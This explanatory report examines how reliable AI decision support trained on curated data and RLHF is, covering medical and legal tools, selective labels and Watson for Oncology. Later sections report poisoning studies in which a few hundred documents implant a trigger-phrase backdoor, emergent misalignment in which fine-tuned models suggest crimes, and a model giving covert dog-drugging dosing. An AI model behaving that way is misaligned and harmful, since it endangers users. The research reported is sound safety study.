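# How reliable is AI decision support trained on curated data and human feedback?

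## What AI decision support is, how it is trained and what reliable means

AI decision support is software that gives a prediction, recommendation or explanation to a person, who then makes the decision. A surgeon may use it to plan an operation, a lawyer to find precedents, an official to assess benefit claims, or someone at home to decide whether to see a doctor about a rash. An AI agent takes the action itself, for example by making a payment or editing a database.

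In American medicine, the clinician's role helps determine whether decision support software is regulated as a medical device. Congress removed some of this software from the legal definition of a device in 2016, and *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates devices, explains which programs the agency considers exempt. According to *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a summary by the law firm Covington, one criterion is that the maker must intend the software to let clinicians review the basis of a recommendation for themselves, so that they do not rely primarily on the recommendation when they diagnose or treat a patient. Because this criterion concerns the maker's intent, meeting it does not show how clinicians use the software in practice.

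### Predictive models and language models

A predictive model outputs a label or a risk score for one defined task. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* (Collins, Dhiman and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of PREDICT, which estimates the chance that a woman with early breast cancer will be alive in five years. A doctor enters the patient's details, and the model returns a percentage that doctor and patient can consider when they discuss treatment.

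Developers train a language model to continue text, then train it further to answer questions and give advice. A tenant might ask a chatbot whether the landlord can keep the deposit because the carpet is worn. The reply, several paragraphs long, may cite a rule, leave out an exception, suggest sending a letter and give no probability. Wording the question differently may produce a different reply.

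The two are hard to judge by the same methods because PREDICT produces only a number, which a researcher can compare five years later with what happened. The answer given to the tenant contains a dozen claims of unequal importance, and often nothing that happens later shows whether the advice was good.

### Training a predictive model

Developers begin by choosing cases. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) uses as its running example ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Its developers used data from 5,909 people who entered the study between 1999 and 2012. Every case needs a label, which for ADNEX is whether the tumour proved malignant or benign. An algorithm then fits the model by adjusting the weight on each patient characteristic until the estimated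 probabilities agree as closely as possible with the labels.

Developers then have to test the model. Scoring it on the cases they fitted it to overstates its accuracy, because the model will have partly matched accidents of that dataset, a fault that statisticians call overfitting. One remedy is cross-validation, in which the developers divide the cases into groups, fit a temporary model on all groups but one, test it on the group they left out, and repeat until they have tested on every group. External validation is a more demanding test that uses people from another place or period. Researchers externally validated ADNEX on 894 women from the years 2015 to 2019, of whom 434 had a malignant tumour.

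Collins and colleagues dislike calling a model "validated" once it has been through this. Performance varies between hospitals, countries and years, so no study can show that a model will always be valid. They also think the word wrongly suggests that the model is approved for use.

People decide which clinics contribute data, which patients to include, which characteristics to record and how to define the outcome. But nobody rates the model's outputs during training. The model is trained only to match the labels, and expert opinion enters the training only where a label is itself an opinion, such as a radiologist's reading of a scan used in place of a tissue test.

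### Training a language model

Language models take more steps to train, and people intervene in more ways. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a sequence that starts with data curation. Curated data are training examples that people choose, check or write to a quality standard. At this stage, curation is mostly filtering on a huge scale. Developers collect text from across the internet, remove duplicates, screen out harmful material and try to improve the balance of topics and sources.

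The next stage is pretraining, in which the model processes billions or trillions of examples and the training algorithm adjusts it to predict what text comes next. The resulting base model contains a great deal of information but has little tendency to answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the later stages of training, gives an example. When given the opening words of a sentence about who was US president in 2006, one large base model names George W. Bush, then continues with unrelated text about gambling law, plant breeders' rights and calendar trivia. A model with further training gives only the name and the dates of the presidency.

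That further training has a standard three-part form, which OpenAI established with its InstructGPT model in 2022:

1. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model to imitate chosen example answers. The method is still next-word prediction, but on carefully prepared questions and replies.
2. Raters then make preference comparisons. They see two or more answers to the same question and pick the better one. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, usually a copy of the fine-tuned model that they adapt to output a single score, which predicts how highly raters would judge any answer.
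3. In reinforcement learning the language model generates many answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the language model towards the kinds of answer that score well.

The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert explains that supervised fine-tuning trains the model word by word to reproduce one given reply, while RLHF works on whole answers and also uses negative examples, so the model learns which replies to avoid as well as which to favour.

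One variant, direct preference optimisation, omits the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the raters' pairs, making the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. Another variant replaces the rater's opinion with a verifiable reward, which a program gives by checking the answer against a known result, such as the solution to a mathematics problem, or by running tests that computer code must pass. Verifiable rewards suit questions that have a checkable answer, and the tenant's question does not have one.

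People choose data for pretraining, choose or write it for supervised fine-tuning, and give feedback at the preference stage. In the report that accompanied Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, for example, Anthropic lists public web text, public and private datasets, and synthetic data generated by other models. It cleans these by deduplication and classification. It also engages workers through outside platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". Much of a modern system's training data may have passed through another model, and Bengio and colleagues say that synthetic data are making the later stages of training less dependent on human labour.

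Users rarely use the model on its own. Developers add other components, such as filters that block some inputs and outputs, or a connection to web search, and these also affect the advice.

### Four meanings of "reliable"

Bengio and colleagues define reliability as the extent to which a system functions as its developer or user intends. This definition is reasonable but too broad to test. Engineers have long divided reliability into narrower properties. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, draw on aviation, nuclear power and the car industry to separate consistency, robustness, predictability and safety from accuracy, and *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) applies the same categories to conventional models as well as agents. A slightly different division is more useful for decision support, because a person decides how to act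 on the output.

The most familiar meaning of "reliable" is accuracy on average, the share of answers that are right. This is easy to report, but Rabanser and colleagues point out that it cannot distinguish a system that always fails on the same recognisable tasks from one that fails equally often at random, though a user can work around the first kind of failure. It also ignores how serious the errors are, so a misspelt drug name and a tenfold overdose each count as one mistake.

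Calibration is agreement between a system's stated confidence and the share of its answers that prove correct. Of the cases to which the system attaches 80% confidence, about 80% should turn out right. Calibration is separate from the ability to rank cases, which statisticians call discrimination. Van Calster and colleagues illustrate the difference by dividing every probability that ADNEX produces by 100. The ranking of patients stays the same, so any measure of ranking gives the same score, but a woman at extremely high risk of cancer would now get a probability too low to justify advanced surgery.

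Reliability can also mean that a system stays steady when the cases change. In the narrowest version, it gives the same answer when asked the same question twice. A harder version requires it to treat differently worded requests alike, such as "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan". The hardest version requires it to stay steady under distribution shift, which is a difference between the cases a system was trained on and the cases it is used for. For example, the patients may be older, the scanner may be newer, the disease may be rarer, or the law may have been amended.

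Finally, a system may be reliable in the sense that people make better decisions with it than without it. Van Calster and colleagues say that good discrimination and calibration are not enough to call a model a decision aid. Whether it improves decisions also depends on how harmful each kind of error is. Surgeons who use ADNEX often perform advanced surgery when the risk of malignancy is at least 10%, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each necessary one. Clinicians from different countries proposed thresholds from 5% to 40%. A 5% threshold means accepting up to nineteen unnecessary operations for each necessary one, and a 40% threshold means accepting up to three for every two. The same model could be worth using at one threshold but not at another.

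Even that calculation assumes that the surgeon follows the threshold, but real users overrule good advice and accept bad advice. Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice, or to treat the lack of a warning as a sign that nothing is wrong, despite evidence to the contrary. When this bias is strong, a tool with a fairly low error rate can still make its users' decisions worse, because they stop catching mistakes they would have caught before.

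A tool can be reliable in one of these senses but not in another. In an invented example, a hospital sees 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have a certain disease, and a tool gives every patient a 10% risk. The tool is perfectly calibrated, since exactly 10% of the people with that score are ill. If any risk under 50% counts as "healthy", it is also right about 900 of the 1,000 patients, but it identifies none of those who are ill. *Foundations of Reliable Inference* (2026) makes a related point with a model that ignores its input and gives every possible answer equal confidence. If those answers are equally common, the model is perfectly calibrated but mostly wrong.

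A better tool flags 150 of the patients and gives each of them a 95% risk, but only 90 of them are ill. A second hospital, where the disease is much rarer, then buys the tool. Suppose the tool flags the same fraction of ill people and the same fraction of healthy people there as it did at the first hospital.

| | First hospital | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Patients who are ill | 100 | 10 |
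| Patients the tool flags | 150 | 75 |
| Flagged patients who are ill | 90 | 9 |
| Patients it classifies correctly | 93% | 93.3% |
| Risk it states for a flagged patient | 95% | 95% |
| Share of flagged patients who are ill | 60% | 12% |

Average accuracy has gone up slightly, but calibration, which was already poor, is now much worse. Whether the second hospital should keep the tool depends on what a flag leads to. If it leads to a cheap blood test, doing 75 tests to find nine of the ten ill patients may be worthwhile. If it leads to an operation, 66 healthy people undergo it. The tool also missed the tenth ill patient. A doctor who would have ordered the test on the symptoms alone sees no warning and sends the patient home.

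### The case for curation

Makers of AI decision support often cite expert involvement as a reason to trust it. For example, Becker's reported in *The health system-affiliated physicians advising OpenAI* that 260 physicians helped OpenAI develop ChatGPT Health. This reasoning is better than its use in marketing might suggest.

Training on curated examples builds on pretraining. A base model has processed textbooks, clinical guidelines and court judgments, along with rumour and sales copy, and it can continue a text in the manner of any of them. It therefore already has most of the knowledge that good advice requires. Further training has to bring out the careful expert's way of answering and suppress the others, and good examples do that directly. The research paper *LIMA*, which Lambert quotes, takes this idea furthest. It proposes that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge and abilities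 in pretraining, that later training mainly teaches it which style of answer to use, and that a fairly small set of examples could therefore be enough.

Preference comparisons then capture judgement that examples cannot. An experienced physician may be unable to write down the rule for when to reassure a worried patient and when to send the patient to hospital, but can usually say which of two replies handled it better. RLHF was developed for problems like this, where people can recognise a good result more easily than they can specify one. The reward model applies the physician's judgement to questions that no physician has seen. Individual raters make mistakes, but if those mistakes are independent, they should cancel out over many ratings. When testers find a weak spot, developers can commission more examples there. The argument is even simpler for predictive models, because representative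 cases with correct labels are what fitting needs. On this view, developers can make advice dependable with enough effort and money, and each improvement in the data should improve the answers.

Lambert rejects *LIMA*'s version of the claim. A few thousand examples can greatly change a model's style and raise its scores on some narrow tests, but the gains do not always carry over to harder abilities, and later training, especially reinforcement learning, changes much more than style. A defender of curation can accept all of this and keep the general claim, because showing that a small dataset is not enough is an argument for more expert data.

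The claim also rests on a weaker assumption, that experts' approval during training goes together with correct advice in use. The labels in the ADNEX data record what each tumour turned out to be. When a physician picks the better of two replies, the label records only how the physician compared them, before any patient has acted on either.

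## How training data are selected and what selection leaves out

ADNEX's developers had about 6,000 patients and one clear question about each. Developers of a language model start with more text than anyone could read, and they rarely have a way to tell good text from bad that is as decisive as a tissue test. Both have to decide what goes into the dataset, and those decisions limit what the finished system can get right.

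### From source to dataset

A medical corpus often starts as text from the open web. *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap* (2026) used the 640-gigabyte German portion of FineWeb2, a collection of web pages that includes news, blogs and forum posts. To find the medical documents, the researchers had a language model label a sample, then used those labels to train a simpler, cheaper classifier that could sort millions of pages. This kind of filtering mainly tests for topic, so a forum post that recommends a useless cancer diet could pass as easily as a clinical guideline.

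Developers also remove duplicates, because a page that appears a thousand times counts a thousand times in training. They check for overlap between the training data and the test questions, which would inflate the test score. *MedLLM* (2026), which describes a small medical language model, reports that a search of the selected web text found no exact copies of test questions. A second search, for runs of 20 words shared with the test questions, flagged 22 passages, about 0.0018% of the total, but the matches were only stock biomedical phrases. Neither search would catch a reworded test question.

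Developers of a predictive model must also choose which outcome to predict, and someone has to label each case with that outcome. A label can record a fact, such as what a video shows, or a judgement, such as whether the video breaks a rule. *Judging facts, judging norms* gives examples of systems that predict facts but are used to support judgements. Courts use predictions of whether a defendant will reoffend when they decide on bail, sentences and probation, but records of who reoffended don't include anyone's view of what sentence would be fair.

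Balancing changes how often each kind of case appears in the training data. *MEDSYN* (2026) used two fine-tuning sets of 3,000 examples each. One was drawn at random from a general collection of medical images, and the other was half microscopy, which models tended to underuse as evidence. Because the sets were the same size, the amount of data could not explain a difference in results. Balancing can distort a model's risk estimates. If developers raise a rare disease from 1% of cases to 50% to give the model enough examples, its probabilities for that disease will be far too high for an ordinary clinic until someone corrects them.

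### What selection improves

In *LIMA*, the best-known experiment on small, carefully chosen datasets, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on 1,000 examples. They took 750 from community websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow and wrote most of the others themselves. Crowd workers then compared LIMA's replies to 300 prompts with those of other models. They rated LIMA's reply as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and they tended to prefer LIMA to a model of the same size that the researchers had fine-tuned on an existing set of 52,000 examples.

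Further tests on a smaller model measured the effects of quality and quantity separately. With 2,000 examples from Stack Exchange, filtering raised the average helpfulness score by half a point on a six-point scale. Making the filtered set up to sixteen times larger brought no further gain. These results support curation, but the filter selected for popularity and tone. It kept answers with at least ten net votes and dropped those that were very short, very long or written in the first person. Nobody checked whether each answer was correct. The helpfulness scores came from ChatGPT, and the crowd workers relied only on their own impression of which reply was better.

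One of LIMA's replies was clear and well organised but would help someone drug an animal in secret. A user complained about a neighbour's barking dog and asked what to slip into its food that would look natural. The reply included a claim to have quietened dogs with Benadryl before, followed by details of side effects, tablet sizes and dosing. Only 13 of the 1,000 training examples dealt with harmful requests. Zhou and colleagues accept that LIMA was less robust than commercial products.

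More recent medical experiments have used tasks with known answers, and their results are mixed. *Harnessing Large Language Models for Biomedical Named Entity Recognition* (2025) concerns a narrow task, marking every mention of a disease, chemical or gene in a text. It uses the F1 score, which falls when a model misses a mention or marks something wrongly. On a set of disease names, a model trained on half of the curated examples scored 88.3%, against 86.8% for a model trained on all of them. Training on only a quarter lowered the score to 82.1%. Half was also the best amount on two of the other three datasets.

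A small language model from the same family as the model in training made that selection, not a physician. When the researchers replaced the small model with BioGPT, which specialises in biomedical text, results were worse on all four datasets. In this case, the gain from choosing examples did not depend on medical expertise in the filter.

Selecting training examples for medical question answering saved effort but did not improve accuracy in one study. *Knowledge or Reasoning?* (2025) compared a model trained only on examples whose written reasoning led to the correct answer with a model trained on the full set. The first answered 52.6% of questions correctly, and the second 52.8%. Selecting examples by difficulty instead lowered accuracy to 49.3%, although the same approach can match or beat training on full datasets in mathematics. A rule for choosing good examples in one field may therefore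 work poorly in another.

Selected text may also add little knowledge. After training on its medical web pages, *MedLLM* still scored very low on two sets of medical exam questions. It improved mainly on a third set, where the answer can be found in a passage supplied with each question. Its developers concluded that selection had moved the model towards medical topics and style without giving it the answers. The model has fewer than a billion parameters, so a larger one might learn more from the same pages.

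These experiments measured raters' preferences, recognition of terms and exam answers. None tested legal advice or measured whether people made better decisions with the model's help.

### Cases with no recorded outcome

A hospital has a tissue result only for a tumour that somebody removed or sampled. Most outcomes that predictive models are meant to predict are likewise known only for the cases that somebody chose to test, treat or release. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

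Suppose that 1,000 patients come to a clinic and doctors test 300 of them for a disease. Ninety of the 300 (30%) test positive, and 35 of the 700 untested patients (5%) also have the disease. The disease rate in the clinic is therefore 12.5%, but a developer who trains only on the test results has a dataset in which the rate is 30%, even if every label is correct. If the developer adds the untested patients and labels them all as healthy, the rate in the dataset falls to 9%, and 35 ill patients are wrongly labeled as healthy.

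Adjusting for age and symptoms may not correct the bias from training a model only on patients who were tested, because doctors choose whom to test partly on things the record omits, such as how unwell a patient looks. Two patients can have identical records even though only one looked ill enough to test. The model will give both the same risk estimate, based on patients like the one who looked ill.

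Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017), in *The Selective Labels Problem*, studied bail decisions, where a court learns whether a defendant fails to return for a hearing only if the judge released that defendant. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains that detention hides the outcomes that bail risk tools predict, which are missed hearings and new offences. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists hiring, credit, child welfare and social media moderation as other areas where researchers have met the same problem.

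The missing outcomes make a model hard to test as well as hard to train. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls working for a company that wanted to use machine learning for small loans. When the model would have refused a loan that an officer approved, the company could check whether the borrower had repaid. It had no repayment records for loans that officers had refused, so it could measure the benefit of a stricter model but could not tell whether a more generous one would expand credit safely.

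Lakkaraju and colleagues used the fact that some judges are more lenient than others. If a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict one releases 70 of another 100, researchers can take the lenient judge's 90 and remove the 20 whom the model scores as riskiest. That leaves 70 people with known outcomes to compare with the strict judge's 70. The comparison is fair only if both judges received similar defendants, and it leaves out the ten whom even the lenient judge detained.

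A randomised trial can better measure how a model's advice changes the quality of people's decisions. If a lender assigns applications at random to officers who see the advice and officers who do not, the two groups of applicants will, on average, contain the same number of people who would repay. If the officers with advice approve ten fewer of these people, they must have refused ten more, though nobody can identify which ones. D'Amour explains that a method by Ben-Michael and colleagues uses this reasoning to measure the change in decision quality exactly.

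The trial cannot give an exact result for the model acting alone. Let *p* be the share of applicants whom the officers refuse and the model would approve. Let the cost be 1 for approving someone who defaults and *c* for refusing someone who would have repaid. If all the disputed applicants would default, the model's approvals add a cost of 1 each. If all would repay, the officers' refusals add a cost of *c* each. A comparison of the model with a single group of officers is therefore uncertain over a range of (1 + *c*) × *p*. With equal costs and 10% of applicants in dispute, the range is 0.2 per applicant, equal to the cost of 20 defaults per 100 applications. Pooling both arms of the trial can narrow this range but does not remove it.

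A clinic can use a simpler remedy and test some of the people it would normally leave out. If the clinic in the example tests 100 of its 700 untested patients at random, it should find about five who are ill. Each of these 100 patients then counts as seven in the training data, and the estimated rate of illness is about 12.5%. The estimate is rough because the sample is small, and it could be anywhere from about 10% to 17%. The clinic also has to pay for 100 tests that its doctors thought unnecessary. A court would find this method hard to justify because it would have to release defendants at random.

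Without new data, developers have to rely on assumptions. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections often fail even when the record contains everything the decision-maker saw. These corrections give extra weight to tested patients who resemble untested ones, which is impossible if doctors never test patients of a certain kind. They propose treating consistent expert decisions as labels, so if doctors always send such patients home, the model can learn that they are low risk. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) reports simulations in which combining expert decisions with known outcomes gave the best predictions, except when experts shared a bias. In that case their agreement is weak evidence, because the model learns the bias as if it were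 an outcome.

The problem remains open. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains only partial answers when judges act on information outside the record. Exact answers require assuming that, among people with the same record, selection is unrelated to the outcome, and that every kind of person had some chance of being selected.

### Spending as a stand-in for need

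A health system can record an outcome for every patient and still train its model on the wrong outcome. Many American health systems offer extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex needs, and they use commercial software to find those patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used product at a large academic hospital, with records from 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 White patients. The software used a year of insurance claims, but not race, to predict each patient's health care costs for the following year.

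The model predicted cost well. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. But at the score that automatically identified a patient for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8. Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so a model that predicts spending accurately will underestimate how ill Black patients are. The researchers list possible reasons for the lower spending, including transport, work and childcare, distrust of the health system and the way doctors treat Black patients.

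Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models that differed only in the outcome they predicted, to isolate the effect of that choice. The table describes the 3% of patients with the highest scores from each model.

| Outcome the model predicts | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
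| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

A buyer who judged the models by how well they identified expensive patients would have picked the one trained on total costs. There was precedent for this, since the Society of Actuaries used cost prediction to compare ten leading products. Doctors made the final choice for many patients but did little to correct the original software's selections. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked at random among patients with similar scores.

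This error was largely repairable. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then replaced future cost with an index that combined cost and health, keeping the patients, inputs and training method the same. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%.

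The new target is still an approximation. A chronic condition enters the record only when somebody diagnoses it, and Black patients in the study made fewer outpatient visits than White patients despite having more recorded illness. The count may therefore miss more of their conditions. Choosing the sickest patients also assumes that they benefit most from the programme, but neither cost nor a count of illnesses measures that benefit. The study covers one type of predictive model, but the researchers point to similar substitutions elsewhere. Hiring software may predict supervisors' ratings rather than the quality of work, and policing software predicts recorded crime, which depends partly on where the police look.

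### Watson for Oncology and the expertise of one hospital

Training can be too narrow even when experts choose both the cases and the right answers. IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, predates today's language models, but IBM offered the familiar assurance that leading specialists, in this case from Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York, had trained it. *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, Scientific American's reprint of a 2017 investigation by the medical news site STAT, reported that the recommendations came entirely from this training. Watson searched the medical literature only for studies to display alongside them.

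STAT's reporters watched three of the hospital's oncologists and five IBM engineers prepare Watson for bladder cancer. The doctors had to decide what it should recommend when a cancer persisted after six rounds of chemotherapy. They had no randomised trial to guide them, and surgery seldom cured such patients. They still had to mark each option green (recommended), orange (alternative) or red (not recommended). A doctor abroad would see the colour without hearing the discussion. One of the lead trainers, Andrew Seidman, called the result "a very unapologetic bias" and defended it as the product of vast experience, which doctors who rarely see a given cancer lack.

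The training cases were another weakness. According to STAT's *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (2018), an IBM executive told managers in 2017 that one or two doctors had trained the system for each type of cancer, using invented patients. The number of cases ranged from 106 for ovarian cancer to 635 for lung cancer and was chosen without statistical advice. In one example, Watson recommended chemotherapy with bevacizumab for a man with lung cancer and severe bleeding, although bevacizumab carries a warning about fatal haemorrhage.

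Memorial Sloan Kettering replied that it believed this recommendation came from system testing and that no real patient had received it. The documents did not mention harm to any patient, and Fortune (2018) reported that IBM called the account "not an accurate or timely representation". The hospital also gave a reasonable argument for using invented cases. It had used past patients at first, but their treatment soon became outdated, while invented cases could cover newer options. Such cases can work if they resemble the patients the system will be used for. Jonathan Chen, a Stanford physician, told STAT he wanted to see evidence that they did.

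IBM and its customers mostly tested Watson by concordance, the share of cases in which it agreed with local doctors. *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) pooled studies from China, India and South Korea. For the 1,738 patients with complete data, the doctors' choice was one of Watson's recommended treatments in 55% of cases and one of its "for consideration" options in another 29%. Researchers could report either 55% or 84% agreement for the same patients, depending on whether they counted the "for consideration" options. In another 10% of cases, the doctors chose a treatment that Watson advised against.

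Agreement also varied with place and disease. A Danish hospital found about 33% agreement and decided not to buy the system. *Artificial Intelligence in Decision-Making for Colorectal Cancer Treatment Strategy* reports 91% agreement overall at a Shanghai hospital, but 72% for stage II rectal cancer. *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence* attributes much of the disagreement in Thailand to regional guidelines and much of that in China to cost. South Korean researchers reported that national insurance did not cover the treatment Watson most often recommended for breast cancer.

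The rate of agreement between Watson and the doctors does not establish how good Watson's advice was, because both could make the same mistake, and when they disagreed, the doctors may have been wrong. The IBM executive whose slides STAT obtained wrote that the concordance studies were "designed in a way that makes negative findings unlikely".

Suwanvecho, Suwanrusme and colleagues (2021), in *Comparison of an oncology clinical decision-support system's recommendations with actual treatment decisions*, used a better design. At Bumrungrad International Hospital in Thailand, they paired Watson's option with the treatment the patient's own doctor had chosen, and a panel of oncologists judged each pair without knowing which was which. Of 313 pairs, the panel found Watson's option unacceptable in 75 and the doctor's in 47. Both counts include 28 pairs in which it rejected both options. When the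 panel found both acceptable but preferred one, it chose Watson's option 18 times and the doctor's 14 times.

These figures are hard to read as error rates. The panel did not review the 166 pairs in which the two treatments were identical, so a shared mistake would have counted as a success. The researchers also left out cases for which Watson's options were unavailable in Thailand, which removed one likely source of bad advice. But the panel came from the same hospital and defined "acceptable" as consistent with that hospital's practice, which favoured the local doctors. IBM employees co-wrote the study.

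Broader expertise might have fixed some of these problems. The executive's slides proposed using more cases, with statisticians setting the minimum numbers, or adapting standard guidelines to each country. IBM said it had since added national guidelines for several cancers. Bumrungrad added its own practices to Watson, including Japanese guidelines for stomach cancer, but some of its oncologists saw little point in a system that repeated the practices they had just given it.

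The adapted version was more useful at a hospital in Mongolia that had no cancer specialists. Nan Chen, who ran the Watson programme at Bumrungrad and whose company owned most of the Mongolian hospital, told STAT that doctors in Mongolia followed the recommendations nearly 100% of the time. These patients probably had the most to gain from a distant specialist's knowledge, but their doctors were the least able to spot a recommendation that a specialist would have rejected.

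## Errors that remain in vetted data and vetted sources

A collection can cover the right cases and still contain false statements. Developers can check only a sample of their filtered text by hand, which catches common faults but easily misses rare ones. If one document in 100,000 is false, someone who reads 1,000 documents at random has about a 1% chance of finding a false one, and would need to read about 300,000 for a 95% chance.

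### Small amounts of false medical text

*Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Alber, Yang and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of a share that small. The researchers replaced part of The Pile, a public collection of training text, with medical misinformation and trained language models on the result. According to the study's supplement, most of the medical concepts in The Pile come from PubMed, an index of biomedical research, so its medical content was much better than health rumours from the web.

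Replacing 0.001% of the training tokens (words and word fragments) with false medical text made the models more likely to repeat medical errors. When the false text concerned vaccines, this replacement increased harmful content by 4.8%. The rise is modest, but the corrupted models still matched clean ones on the public benchmarks that developers use for medical models. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* reports similar results for models fine-tuned on bad medical data. The benchmarks probably fail to detect such errors because their questions cover hundreds of topics, so a model can be wrong about one vaccine and lose almost no marks.

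Alber and colleagues also proposed checking the model's medical statements against a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships such as which drugs treat which diseases, and flagging those that don't match. This check caught 91.9% of the harmful content, with an F1 score of 85.7%. Together these figures imply that about one flag in five was a false alarm. If the database is out of date, the check could also flag a correct statement about a new drug.

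Carew, who summarised the study for other physicians, was concerned about the growing number of predatory journals, which charge authors to publish but do little real review. A filter that accepts every journal article would also accept articles from these journals.

Training larger models on more text does not necessarily dilute false material enough to make them safer. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested 72 models of between 600 million and 13 billion parameters and found that 250 bad documents were enough to implant a hidden fault at every size. The largest models trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest, and the bad documents made up only 0.00016% of their training tokens. A hundred documents were not enough. In fine-tuning, too, the number of bad examples mattered more than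 their share.

The fault implanted in the main experiment made a model produce gibberish whenever its input contained a particular phrase. Wrong advice is probably harder to implant, because accurate pages about a vaccine counteract a false claim about it, while no clean page contains the special phrase. The result therefore does not establish that 250 false articles would change a large model's medical advice, but it is a good reason to distrust assurances about the percentage of data that is clean. A dataset for the 13-billion-parameter model could be 99.999% clean and still contain about 1,500 poisoned documents of the length Souly and colleagues used.

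### Wrong advice that affects other subjects

False examples can also change a model's answers on subjects the examples don't cover. Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025 when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to answer coding requests with insecure code. The model then gave malicious replies to questions unrelated to code, an effect known as emergent misalignment.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) extended the experiment to advice. The researchers had a model write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and personal finance, along with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. An obviously wrong answer might tell someone never to see a doctor, while the subtly wrong ones had more technical detail and were harder to spot. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on each set, then asked it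 44 general questions and counted the replies that showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

Training on wrong answers caused misalignment in every field, while training on correct answers caused none. Subtle errors had slightly more effect than obvious ones. When a user wanted money quickly, one model trained on wrong car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Models trained on bad advice were also more likely than the model trained on insecure code to give users harmful advice.

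According to Wang and colleagues, the effect arises because a model learns in pretraining to imitate many kinds of speaker, some of them cynical or malicious. Fine-tuning on wrong advice strengthens the patterns that make wrong advice more probable, and these patterns also affect the model's other behaviour. The researchers found an internal feature that was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

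In one experiment, researchers kept a dataset at 6,000 examples and varied the share that was wrong. Mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice was subtly wrong, or when 75% of the code was insecure. At 5%, the misalignment score was zero, although an internal feature linked to misalignment had already become more active. A vetted set of medical answers should have an error rate far below 25%, and honest mistakes vary more than answers a model was told to get wrong. Ordinary errors in a vetted dataset are therefore unlikely to produce the full effect, but a large batch of wrong answers from a careless or hostile supplier could.

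Wang and colleagues repaired the insecure-code model by fine-tuning it on only 120 examples of secure code, which cut its misaligned replies to 0.1%, a single ambiguous case. The same number of examples of correct health advice also removed most of the misaligned replies, leaving 0.5%. At the end of retraining, however, the model given health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one given secure code. The researchers did not try the repair on a model trained on wrong medical advice.

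*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that emergent misalignment is broad but uneven. A fine-tuned model may behave badly on some test questions and normally on others, so a short test could miss the problem.

### Answering from a vetted library

Developers can give a model documents to answer from instead of relying on what it learned in training. In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches a library for relevant passages and adds them to the user's question, and the model writes an answer that cites them. Developers can update the library without retraining the model, which matters in law. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) gives the example of OpenAI's o3 model, which applied the Chevron doctrine in an administrative law exam. Under that doctrine, courts deferred to agencies' reading of unclear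 statutes, but the Supreme Court had overruled it in June 2024, a month after the model's training data ended.

Vendors made strong claims for this method. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and an executive at Thomson Reuters, which owns the rival Westlaw, said that retrieval reduced hallucinations to nearly zero. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested both companies' tools and traced errors to several points in the process.

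The search may return the wrong documents. Most search software looks for text that resembles the question, but resemblance is a poor guide to relevance in law. One question concerned the "moral wrong doctrine", which deals with mistakes of fact in criminal cases, but LexisNexis's tool relied on a source that defined "moral turpitude", an unrelated term. When another question asked whether a court should dismiss a lawsuit over a plane crash, Thomson Reuters's tool found material on motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases, although the answer depended on the law of negligence. The software would have needed to do some legal analysis before it could search well.

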